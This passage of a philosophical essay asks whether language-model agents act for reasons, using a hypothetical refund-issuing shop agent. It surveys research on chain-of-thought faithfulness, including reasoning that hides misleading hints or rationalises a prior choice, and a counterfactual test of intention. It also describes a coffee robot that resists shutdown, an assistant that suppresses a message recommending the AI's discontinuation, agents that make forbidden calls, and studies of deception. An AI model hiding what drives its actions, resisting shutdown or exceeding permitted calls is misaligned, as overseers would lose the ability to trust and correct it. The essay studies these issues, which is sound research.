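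The most extreme version is Swampman, whom Davidson introduced in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy walks home, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it has no thoughts until it has had time to acquire a history, because it did not learn its sounds from the things they seem to be about.

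Many readers find this incredible, and Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, calls the reasoning behind it fallacious. He grants that some concepts depend on causal contact with their objects, but denies that rationality in general does. That seems a fair objection to the extreme case, since Swampman may be unable to remember Davidson's friends, whom it has never met, and still be able to add. For the shop's agent, though, the concepts at issue are those of charges, orders and refunds, and it is reasonable to ask what contact it has had with these things.

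A model that has learned only from text has indirect contact with things such as refunds, because people dealt with refunds and wrote about them, and their writing shaped the model's weights. Davidson is looser in some places than in others about the contact required. He says a thought about squid must "somehow" trace back to squid, and text might provide that link, but he also says an artefact must have learned from its own causal interactions with the world. He mentions correspondence as one way of getting to know a person, so he did not think all acquaintance had to be face to face.

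Tool use also gives the agent its own interactions with the world. The lookup returns two charges because there were two, the refund moves money, and the next lookup shows the change. If the customer then writes that only 20 euros arrived, she and the agent are both responding to the same payment and to each other, which is close to Davidson's basic case of communication. It falls short of what he required in one respect, because the model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while the agent works. Unless the scaffold keeps notes, the agent starts its next conversation having learned nothing from this one.

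Reinforcement learning changes the weights. But if the training tasks use a simulated shop, the model has dealt with simulated refunds, and Davidson's example of the cogs raises the question of whether its word "refund" means real refunds. The human writing it learned from helps connect the word to real refunds, and training on live systems would do so more directly.

How much history tools can supply also depends on what the thought is about. A card charge consists largely of entries in payment systems, so an agent that reads and changes those entries is dealing with the charge itself. It has no such contact with the shoes the customer ordered, and knows about shoes only from what people have written.

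## Experiments on whether written reasoning causes the tool call

Since at least 2023, researchers have been deleting and editing models' written reasoning to see whether the output changes. They use *faithfulness* to mean how accurately the reasoning describes what produced the output.

Written reasoning can affect a tool call without fully explaining it. The shop agent's sentence about the duplicate might make a refund somewhat more likely while the customer's anger makes it much more likely. The sentence would then be a cause of the refund but a poor report of why the agent issued it. Written reasoning can also be accurate and have no effect, if the network would have produced the same call without it. The experiments bear on four cases, because the text may or may not affect the call and may or may not be accurate. A theory like Davidson's, on which reasons are causes, gives a different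 verdict on each case.

| What the written reasoning does | Verdict of a causal theory | Where there are signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| Its content drives the call | The agent may be acting on the stated reason, if the content works in the right way | Agents that have not yet settled on an action; hard problems |
| It helps, but its content does not matter | The stated reason is not the agent's reason | Some older models given worked examples |
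| It is idle, and an internal state with the same content drives the call | The agent may be acting on the stated reason without needing the text | Idle text is common on easy questions and late in long reasoning; the matching internal state is harder to establish |
| It hides what drives the call | The agent acts for some other reason, or for none | Prompts with misleading hints; some yes-or-no comparisons |

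### Cutting, corrupting and padding the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) interfered with a model's reasoning in four ways, which they illustrate with the question of what 5! equals. The model writes that 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, and then that this equals 120. To test whether the model needs all of its reasoning, the researchers cut it off after the first line and ask for the answer. To test whether the model uses what the reasoning states, they change 120 to 100 and check whether the answer changes too. They also reword the reasoning, in case the exact phrasing is what helps, and replace it with rows of dots, in case the model only needs more tokens. The network runs once for every token, so even meaningless tokens give it extra computation.

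Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Neither the extra computation nor the particular phrasing seemed to explain why reasoning improved the answers. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that can compute 5! without writing out the steps will often give the right answer even if the written reasoning is changed.

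*Project Ariadne* (2026) sets out the same kind of test for agents. Let $q$ be the task, $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ the steps of reasoning and $a$ the final answer. The experimenter replaces step $s_k$ with a step $s'_k$ that contradicts it, and runs the agent again from that point:

$$a^* = f(q, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1}, s'_k, s^*_{k+1}, \ldots, s^*_n)$$

The agent writes the starred steps after the change. If $a^*$ differs from $a$, the changed step mattered. If they are the same, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose the experimenter changes the shop agent's sentence to "the second charge is not a duplicate". The agent might then write "but the record shows two identical charges for one order", and refund the money anyway. It still made the refund only because it wrote this further reasoning, so we can't conclude that its reasoning had no effect.

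Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points out that an agent's reasoning also stays in its context and guides later decisions, so a false sentence can do harm many steps later. The studies that intervene directly on agents therefore deserve the most weight.

### Agents that follow the text

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a maze drawn in text as a nine-by-nine grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the model is given the whole grid, writes some reasoning and moves one cell.

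The researchers took the grid from one decision, inserted the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, and made the model choose immediately. Across 396 of these cases, the model gave the move that the inserted reasoning had originally led to a probability of 60 to 67 per cent on average, depending on how much reasoning they inserted. It gave the move it had originally made on that grid 13 to 17 per cent.

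Okcu and colleagues found that adding a single sentence to the reasoning could also change the model's choice. At various points, they inserted a statement that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70 per cent, this changed the choice every time. When the probability was 95 per cent or more, it changed the choice in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases overall.

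This is strong evidence that written reasoning can cause an agent's action, but weaker evidence that the agent acts for the reason in the text. The added sentence only stated a conclusion. Similarly, a clerk who pays whenever a note on her desk reads "pay" is responding to the note's content, but she hasn't been given a reason to pay. The transplanted reasoning comes closer to giving a reason. If it gave the model a false belief about where it was in the maze, the model may have acted for a reason, as people can when their beliefs are false. But the text could have had the same effect just by making a word such as "left" more likely, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

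An agent whose text has a larger effect on its actions is not always a better candidate for acting on reasons. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) took 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a household game, and inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action in each pair. The original model followed the argument 81.75 per cent of the time, while a model trained to evaluate actions followed it 28.25 per cent of the time. The trained model seems to have been better at checking an argument against the situation. Similarly, a clerk who ignores a false note because she can see the order record is responding to reasons better than one who obeys it.

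Text also affects whether an agent uses a tool at all. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six open models tasks ranging from ordinary multiplication to sums with numbers in the trillions. For each task, they used a simple classifier to predict whether the model needed a tool, then started the model's response with a sentence that matched the prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Tool calls fell by 38 per cent, and accuracy by only 1.7 per cent.

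However, models did not always make the tool calls they said they would. When Sun and colleagues told two Llama models to reason before acting about whether they needed a tool, the models wrote that they would call one and then almost never produced a valid call. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent, and the larger one's from 83.1 to 47.9. The models may have lost track of the format for tool calls, in which case the failure is little evidence about whether they had decided to call a tool.

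In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), models first wrote an intermediate result, such as a set of entries in a marking scheme, which should then determine the final output. They often failed to update the output when the intermediate result changed. When the models instead passed that result to a tool, the discrepancy nearly disappeared across eight models and four datasets. Some apparent unfaithfulness may therefore be poor calculation. Similarly, once the shop's agent has written `refund(4411, 40)`, the payment system uses exactly the amount in the call. This ensures that the payment matches the call, but it doesn't explain why the agent made the call.

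### Thoughts that help for the wrong reason

Critics of *ReAct* argued that the content of its thoughts did little for the agent. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* tested this on ALFWorld by changing the thoughts in the worked examples. One version replaced them with a placebo, a stock phrase with no information about the task. Another put all the thoughts at the start of each example, whereas *ReAct* had spread them among the actions.

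| Model (per cent of games won) | Original thoughts | All thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 |

The three GPT models did about as well or better with the placebo, which supports the critics' claim that the content hardly matters. But Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model with the original prompt, fell from 34 wins to 18 with the placebo. It played only 60 games under each condition, but that is still a large difference.

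The experiment also doesn't show whether the agent acts on the thoughts it writes during the game, because the researchers changed the thoughts in its examples instead. An agent could learn little from the examples' thoughts and still act on the thoughts it writes itself. Testing this would require changing a thought in the middle of a game, as Okcu and colleagues did in the maze.

*State over Tokens* (2025) offers an explanation of how written reasoning could help a model even if its meaning in English does not matter. The paper distinguishes the tokens a model writes from the English text a reader finds in them. On this view, the tokens carry the state of a computation from one run of the network to the next, much as beads on an abacus hold a running total. A token's role in that computation may differ from the word's meaning in English. The word "duplicate" might then contribute to the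 refund by marking a stage in the computation, without the network using it to represent anything about the charge.

On a causal theory, the word would then lead to the refund through a deviant chain, like the climber's, which would not make the duplicate charge the agent's reason. The agent could still have another reason, encoded in the tokens in a form that people can't read.

The 2023 experiments give some evidence against the more extreme versions of this idea. Rewording the reasoning did not remove its benefit, which suggests that the benefit did not come from a code hidden in the exact wording. Dots did not provide the same benefit, which suggests that the content of the tokens mattered. But those models predate the widespread use of reinforcement learning on long reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that training which rewards only correct answers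 lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. This fits the worry that rewarding an agent for issuing a refund does not directly reward it for accurately explaining why it did so.

A deployed agent's full text may also be unavailable to anyone trying to read its reasons from it. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2025), which opposes treating intermediate tokens as thoughts, notes that some production models show users only a summary of them. A shop using such a model may not have what the model wrote before the refund.

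### Choices made before the writing starts

Researchers can also look for the decision in the network's activations. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the activations at some point and predicts what the model will do. The usual score is the AUROC. For a probe that predicts tool calls, this is the chance that it ranks a random case that ends in a tool call above a random case that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

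Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In each task, the model received a request and a set of tools and had to decide whether to call one. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted its decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on two sets of tasks.

A successful prediction doesn't show that the model has already decided. If the request is for the weather and there is a weather tool, anyone could predict the call from the prompt, and so could a probe. The researchers therefore tried to change the decision through the activations. They averaged the activations $h$ from cases that ended in a call and from cases that did not, and took the difference between the averages, $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. They then added a multiple of it as the model ran:

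$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a call and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest push, this *steering* changed between 11 and 79 per cent of the decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction of the push. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen explains that it can't play songs. With steering, it reasons that the right response is to set the volume to 100, and makes that call. On one set of tasks, two other models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had led Qwen to make a call. They classified 53 as invented support, meaning that the reasoning relied on facts, default values or user wishes that were not in the prompt.

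Those arguments look like rationalisations of a choice that something else produced, but they may still affect the call. Steering Qwen towards a call succeeded in 62 per cent of cases when it wrote reasoning and 29 per cent when it did not, so the writing may have helped the steering to produce the call. However, the researchers steered the model both before and during writing. More writing therefore meant more steering, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of the model's state before the first word. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for answers to questions and takes no position on whether its steering changes an earlier commitment as such.

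*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must decide whether to act or abstain, found the opposite pattern. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, its probes still did only about as well as a classifier that used only text, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. At the end of the reasoning, their AUROC rose to 0.976. The study compared decisions within families of related cases, which probably made it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting the kind of request. It also warns that a probe at the end may only detect what the reasoning has just stated.

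In other experiments, the model made its choice partway through the reasoning. In the maze, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked the model for a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average, then stayed the same from about the halfway point. When the text explicitly announced a choice, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found a sharper change on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the most important sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most important one. After that sentence the answer rarely changed, though the model often went on to express doubts and check its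 work. Gemma 4, a Google model, reached this point after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. This agrees with earlier work by Bogdan and colleagues (2025). According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, they used repeated sampling to identify sentences that plan or backtrack as especially important.

Scalena and colleagues then corrupted a fifth of the numbers either before or after that point. The answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs when they corrupted the earlier numbers, and in 95 per cent when they corrupted the later ones. This supports the idea that the later text doesn't affect the answer, but the two conditions weren't quite equivalent, since corrupting the later numbers left correct working earlier in the text for the model to use. The study also left out problems that the models could solve without any reasoning, where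 one would most expect none of the text to affect the answer.

Task difficulty seems to matter a good deal. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general-knowledge questions, a probe could often identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before another model reading the text could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the information the probe and the reader gained from each stretch of reasoning was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the gap fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

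By analogy, an agent that sees two identical charges might decide on the refund before it writes about the duplicate, in which case that sentence would not affect the decision. The agent is more likely to need its written reasoning if the customer's bank has reversed part of the payment and she has also returned one of the items.

### What an idle sentence leaves open

Suppose a clerk sees a duplicate charge in an order record, issues the refund and then writes "duplicate charge" in the file. Deleting her note would not have changed what she did, but she still acted for the reason it gives. Arpaly and Schroeder's argument about deliberation suggests that people can act for reasons they haven't first spelt out. An agent can therefore act for a reason even if its written reasoning doesn't cause the tool call, provided that something in the network has the relevant content and does cause the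 call.

An experiment that edits only the context can miss such a state. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model to unlearn a single reasoning step, then asked the question again. After unlearning certain steps, the model wrote reasoning in favour of a different answer. The researchers take this as confirmation that it had been using the content of those steps internally. The result supports the possibility of a reason inside the network, though people did not find the most influential steps plausible.

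For tools, the most suggestive evidence comes from Sun and colleagues. They first had each model attempt the tasks without tools to find out which tasks it failed. A probe could then predict from the activations, before the model wrote anything, whether it would need a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 for all six models. Esakkiraja and colleagues had predicted whether the model *would* make a call, but this probe predicted whether it needed to, which counts in favour of making the call and is therefore closer to the belief half of a primary reason.

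Yet the models often didn't act accordingly. The smallest made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which a model could solve without help. The network contained information about a normative reason, but this did not reliably become the model's motivating reason. Okcu and colleagues describe three especially clear failures in the maze, where the model chose to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the wall blocked the way.

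They also found that a probe on the activations near the end of a stretch of reasoning could predict fairly well how decided the model was. But steering those activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. They conclude that being able to read information from a network doesn't show that the information controls what the network does. They don't conclude that the model didn't use the information, since other interventions might have worked.

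An internal state can be the shop agent's unwritten reason only if it both tracks duplicate charges and causes refunds. So far, experiments on tool calls have provided evidence for these two conditions only separately. Esakkiraja and colleagues found a direction that affects calls, but it may represent only a tendency to make one. Sun and colleagues found a state with more suitable content, but they changed the model's behaviour by adding a sentence, not by altering that state. An agent whose written reasoning doesn't cause its calls could therefore still have an unwritten reason, but researchers have yet to demonstrate one for a tool call.

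### Influences that the text leaves out

Written reasoning sometimes omits what drove the output. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* describes an early demonstration of this by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, in which models gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and justified them without mentioning the bias.

Later studies often plant a misleading hint in the prompt. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. For the shop's agent, the hint could be a line in the customer's file saying that a manager already considers her claim valid. "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Chen et al., 2025) used such hints. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that, in that study, the reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 20 per cent of the cases where models had used it.

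*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found much more disclosure, though often where users would not look. It examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced 12 open models. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In 11.8 per cent, it mentioned the hint in neither. The hint therefore appeared in the reasoning in about 88 per cent of cases, but in the answer in only about a third. The two studies used different models, so they don't show that models in general have become more open. But a shop that reads only the agent's final message to the customer could miss most of the disclosures.

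A hint can be a motivating reason even when the agent's written reasoning doesn't mention it. For example, a manager's opinion counts somewhat in favour of a refund, and an agent might pay the refund because of that opinion while writing only about duplicate charges. The agent would then resemble a corrupt minister who defends her sugar tax on health grounds but has a different motive. Other hidden influences don't count in favour of the action at all.

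Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found influences of this kind without planting any hints. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning correctly about hemispheres. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 runs. In an example from the paper, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

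The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did much worse on one question than on the other, and the difference matched a general tendency to say yes or no to questions of that type. The rate was 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Hidden influences therefore seem much rarer on ordinary comparisons than the experiments with hints would suggest, at least for the better models. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question may lead a model to recall different facts, which would explain some of the inconsistency without any rationalisation.

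When a tendency to say no drives the answer, a causal theory should not count that tendency as a hidden reason. It gives the model no reason to answer "no", even from the model's own point of view, so it explains the answer only as dust explains a sneeze. If an agent denied refunds because of such a tendency and wrote arguments about company policy, it would have no motivating reason for the denial unless those arguments also helped cause it.

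Letting a model reason does not always remove such an influence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models judge sources, with reasoning switched on and off. In both settings, all four responded to whether a source's methods sounded rigorous, but gave sources with impossible statistics almost the same weight as sources with valid ones. A shop's agent with the same weakness might accept a well-written bank statement whose figures don't add up, and write in its reasoning that the statement looks reliable.

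Tool-using agents can also write down a reason against an action and then take the action anyway. *Mind the GAP* flags runs in which the agent's reasoning explicitly mentions risk but the agent still makes a forbidden call. The method finds these runs by matching word patterns, so it can't distinguish weakness of will from a warning that never affected the call.

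## A counterfactual test for what an agent intended

The experiments on written reasoning look for what caused a tool call. An engineer can also test what the call was for, without looking inside the network. A gardener waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build a definition on cases like this. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it, too, was guaranteed to cause that outcome.

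The definition covers the intention *with which* someone acts, as when a clerk pays with the intention of returning a customer's money. It does not cover intentions for the future, which Bratman treated as commitments to plans. An intention in this sense also differs slightly from a motivating reason. The clerk's motivating reason is that the second charge is a duplicate. The test identifies the outcome she was aiming for, which is closer to the pro-attitude in Davidson's primary reason. An agent could pass the test for "the customer gets 40 euros back" even if the duplicate charge had nothing to do with why it acted.

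### The refund in numbers

Suppose the shop's agent assigns a value of 1 to the customer getting her money back, -0.1 to making a tool call, and 0 to the receipt email that the refund also triggers. The agent's only alternative is to wait.

| What the agent does | Money returned | Email sent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `refund(4411, 40)` | Yes | Yes | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Waits | No | No | 0 |
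| Waits, with the return guaranteed | Yes | No | 1 |
| Waits, with the email guaranteed | No | Yes | 0 |

If waiting also guaranteed the return, it would score 1, higher than the refund's 0.9, so the agent intended the return. If waiting guaranteed only the email, it would still score 0, so the agent did not intend the email, even if it knew that a refund always sends one.

The test distinguishes means from side effects. Suppose the payment system has to open a transaction before it can move the money. The agent gains nothing from the open transaction itself. But if a transaction were guaranteed to open while the agent waited, the money would follow and waiting would score 1, so the agent intended to open the transaction as a means. The email comes from the same transaction but leads to nothing the agent values, so it is a side effect.

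Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. In another of their examples, a robot has to acquire beans, work the espresso machine and resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee. It intends all three, because it could skip any step whose result was guaranteed anyway. The definition therefore interests people who worry about AI safety, where a harmful means to a harmless goal is a standard concern.

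### Several reasons, and particular circumstances

Guaranteeing one outcome may not be enough to change what the agent prefers. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, have her friends think well of her and get the tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 1 to her and the donation costs her 1.5 (the example is from the paper, but the numbers are invented), so donating scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If she kept her money and one benefit were guaranteed, she would score 1, still less than donating. If two were guaranteed, she would score 2 and prefer to keep her money.

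The refined definition therefore counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a *set* of outcomes that passes the test and no smaller part of that set does. Any two of Alice's three benefits form such a set, so she intended each of them. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter. A pair of benefits plus the newsletter also passes, but the pair passes without it, so she did not intend the newsletter.

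Another refinement excludes outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose that in a fifth of cases the customer's bank is about to return the money itself, and the agent can't tell which cases these are. If the customer receives the money only once either way, the refund call scores 0.9 on average and waiting scores 0.2. Guaranteeing the return in the other four-fifths of cases raises waiting's score to 1. Guaranteeing it in the bank's cases as well adds nothing, so the definition leaves them out. The agent therefore intentionally caused the return only where the bank was not going to act. The paper's example is a spy who signals to submarines to send them into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to choose the minefield, the spy wanted that outcome but did not intentionally cause it.

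### The causal model behind the definition

The formal version uses a *structural causal influence model*, which is a diagram of a decision with an equation for each of its effects:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{G}, F, P)$$

The graph $\mathcal{G}$ has arrows showing which variables directly affect which. In the refund example, the variables are the decision $D$ (call or wait), chance variables for the money and the email, and a utility $U$, which is the agent's score. Every variable can also depend on background factors, such as whether the bank is about to act. For each variable except the decision, $F$ contains a function that computes its value from the variables that affect it. $P$ gives the probabilities of the background factors. A *setting* $e$ assigns a value to every background factor, and a policy $\pi$ fixes the agent's decision given what it can observe. Together, $\pi$ and $e$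 determine the value of every variable.

Now let $O$ be the outcomes in question. The agent intentionally causes them in setting $e$ if there is a set of variables $Y$ that includes $O$, a collection $W$ that assigns each variable in $Y$ a set of settings, and an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

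The left side is the expected utility of what the agent actually did. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative when, in the settings in $W$, the variables in $Y$ are held at the values they would have had under $\pi$. For the refund, the inequality is 0.9 ≤ 1. The setting $e$ must be among those listed for each outcome in $O$, and removing anything from $Y$ or $W$ must make the inequality false.

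It follows that agents intentionally cause only what they believe they can affect. An intended outcome must also lie on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility, as the money does and the email doesn't. This corrects an earlier definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with a recommender system that scores whenever a user keeps watching, and does best when the user falls asleep with the app on. On the earlier definition, the system intends the user to watch only in the case where he is asleep, which it can't affect.

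The alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ comes from a set of policies that the agent could have followed instead, and someone has to choose this set. Suppose it includes insulting the customer and refusing the refund, for a score of −5. Guaranteeing the return raises the score to −4, and also guaranteeing that she isn't insulted raises it to 1. Taken literally, the definition implies that an agent that politely refunded 40 euros intended that the customer not be insulted. That seems wrong if insulting her was never a realistic option, so someone has to judge which options were realistic before applying the test.

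### From beliefs to behaviour

The definition so far is *subjective*, because the model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. The paper shows why this matters with an old example from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by hitting the pedestrian.

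Nobody can simply read off a language model's beliefs about refunds, so Ward and colleagues add a *behavioural* version. They treat the agent as a function $\Gamma$ that takes a situation and returns a policy. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome changes what it does:

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_{\pi|W}})$$

The same rule about leaving out unnecessary outcomes and settings applies, but $\mathcal{M}$ now represents the actual environment and needs no utility. An engineer could set the payment system to refund duplicate charges automatically, tell the agent so, and see whether it still makes the call.

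The two versions agree if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning it chooses the best policy under every possible change to the model. Guaranteeing the return leaves the refund call's score at 0.9, so an optimal agent would switch to waiting only if waiting then scored at least 0.9, and in that case it also intended the return in the subjective sense. Conversely, if waiting then scores more than 0.9, an optimal agent must switch.

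To handle ties, the test must assume that the agent keeps to its original policy only if that policy is strictly better. If making a call doesn't lower the agent's score, then calling and waiting both score 1 once the return is guaranteed. The agent might make the call anyway, and the behavioural test would miss its intention. Models that make many unnecessary tool calls, such as those Sun and colleagues tested, could easily fail the test this way.

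### What the paper found in real systems

Ward and colleagues first apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies. The coin is normally at the far right of the level. An agent trained only on such levels keeps running to the right even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changes course, which indicates that it did intend to get the coin. On normal levels, both agents might have seemed to be pursuing the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every possible set of outcomes is infeasible, so the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason.

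They then test GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They give it a scenario, then give it the same scenario with added words that guarantee some outcome. If the meaning of its reply changes, they count that outcome as intended.

| Scenario | Added to the prompt | Change in GPT-4's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | From "get emergency help, don't self-treat" to recommending aspirin | It intended the user to get medical help |
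| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stops hinting | It intended this |
| The same | The user says "apple" | It goes on hinting at bananas | It did not intend "apple" |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user already knows how to make C-4 | From translating to refusing | Taken at face value, it intended the user to learn this |

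In a variant of the banana game, GPT-4 is told that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It hints at monkeys, and once the user mentions one, it moves on to bananas. The paper treats this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the means as well as the end. The exchange is weaker evidence than the others, because the user said "monkey" in response to GPT-4's hint. A proper test would compare it with a conversation in which the user says the word unprompted.

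Each of these demonstrations is a single exchange, and the paper reports no rates over repeated runs. The comparison with "apple" is the most convincing part, since it shows that GPT-4 did not drop its hints just because the user had named a fruit.

The test goes wrong in the explosives case, and the paper offers two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. If so, the paper says, GPT-4 may have intended to instruct the user. But on either explanation, the added sentence seems to have changed GPT-4's response because it named an explosive, not because it made the user's knowledge certain. One could check this by adding "these are instructions for C-4" without the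 claim that the user already knows them. If GPT-4 still refused, its refusal would not be evidence that it had wanted to teach the user.

### Whether a prompt can guarantee an outcome

As the explosives case shows, adding a sentence to a prompt can change several things about a language model's situation at once, whereas moving a coin changes one fact about a game. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that, in experiments on what models believe, it is hard to tell whether a changed prompt has changed the model's beliefs, led it to play a role, or given it an incentive to behave differently. If the shop's agent reads that the bank will return the money automatically, it may believe this and see no need to pay, or it may treat the sentence as a hint that the shop doesn't want it to pay.

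Ward (2025) later raised a related worry in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, that language models may adapt for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt. He thinks ascribing intentions to a system is more plausible if it adapts robustly, across many environments, in pursuit of coherent goals. He finds the evidence surprisingly inconclusive on whether current systems meet his conditions for personhood, one of which is agency.

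Better experiments could deal with part of this. *Propensity Inference* (2026) places models in several simulated workplaces and measures how often they violate human intentions as features of the workplace change, such as whether the AI's goals conflict with the humans' and how much irrelevant text there is. In one workplace, an assistant that prioritises chat messages can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The study doesn't apply Ward and colleagues' test, because it doesn't guarantee outcomes, but the test would be easy to add. Researchers could tell the assistant that the AI will stay in use whatever the message recommends. If suppression then became much rarer, and adding an irrelevant sentence instead had no such effect, that would be good evidence that the assistant had suppressed the message to keep the AI running.

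Research on deception needs a test of this kind. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes models that produce a falsehood because training made those words likely from models that favour it because they expect it to mislead. Suppose the shop's agent writes that refunds take 30 days when they take three. If it did so to make the customer drop her complaint, it should make the claim less often when she has already decided to drop it. If it was only repeating a common error, her decision should make no difference. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) instead defines deception without reference to intention, because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

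### Assuming a rational agent

The test that Ward and colleagues propose assumes that one can understand the system as using a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and they say it is unclear how far this is true of language models. They add that the observer's causal model has to match the agent's. They still think the test is useful for GPT-4, which adapts fairly well across tasks as different as programming and translation. They also cite a theoretical result that any approximately optimal agent must have learned an approximate causal model.

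This defence seems to overrate the agents of the time, and it still needs evidence for current ones. An agent that refunds a duplicate charge in 88 per cent of runs and asks for a receipt in the rest is not choosing the better option every time, unless it values the two equally. The model in Okcu and colleagues' maze was not optimal either, since it walked into walls even though it could say that they were walls. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the training score is a more natural candidate for the utility. But as Ward points out, an agent need not adopt that score as its goal, and the CoinRun agent that ignored coins did not.

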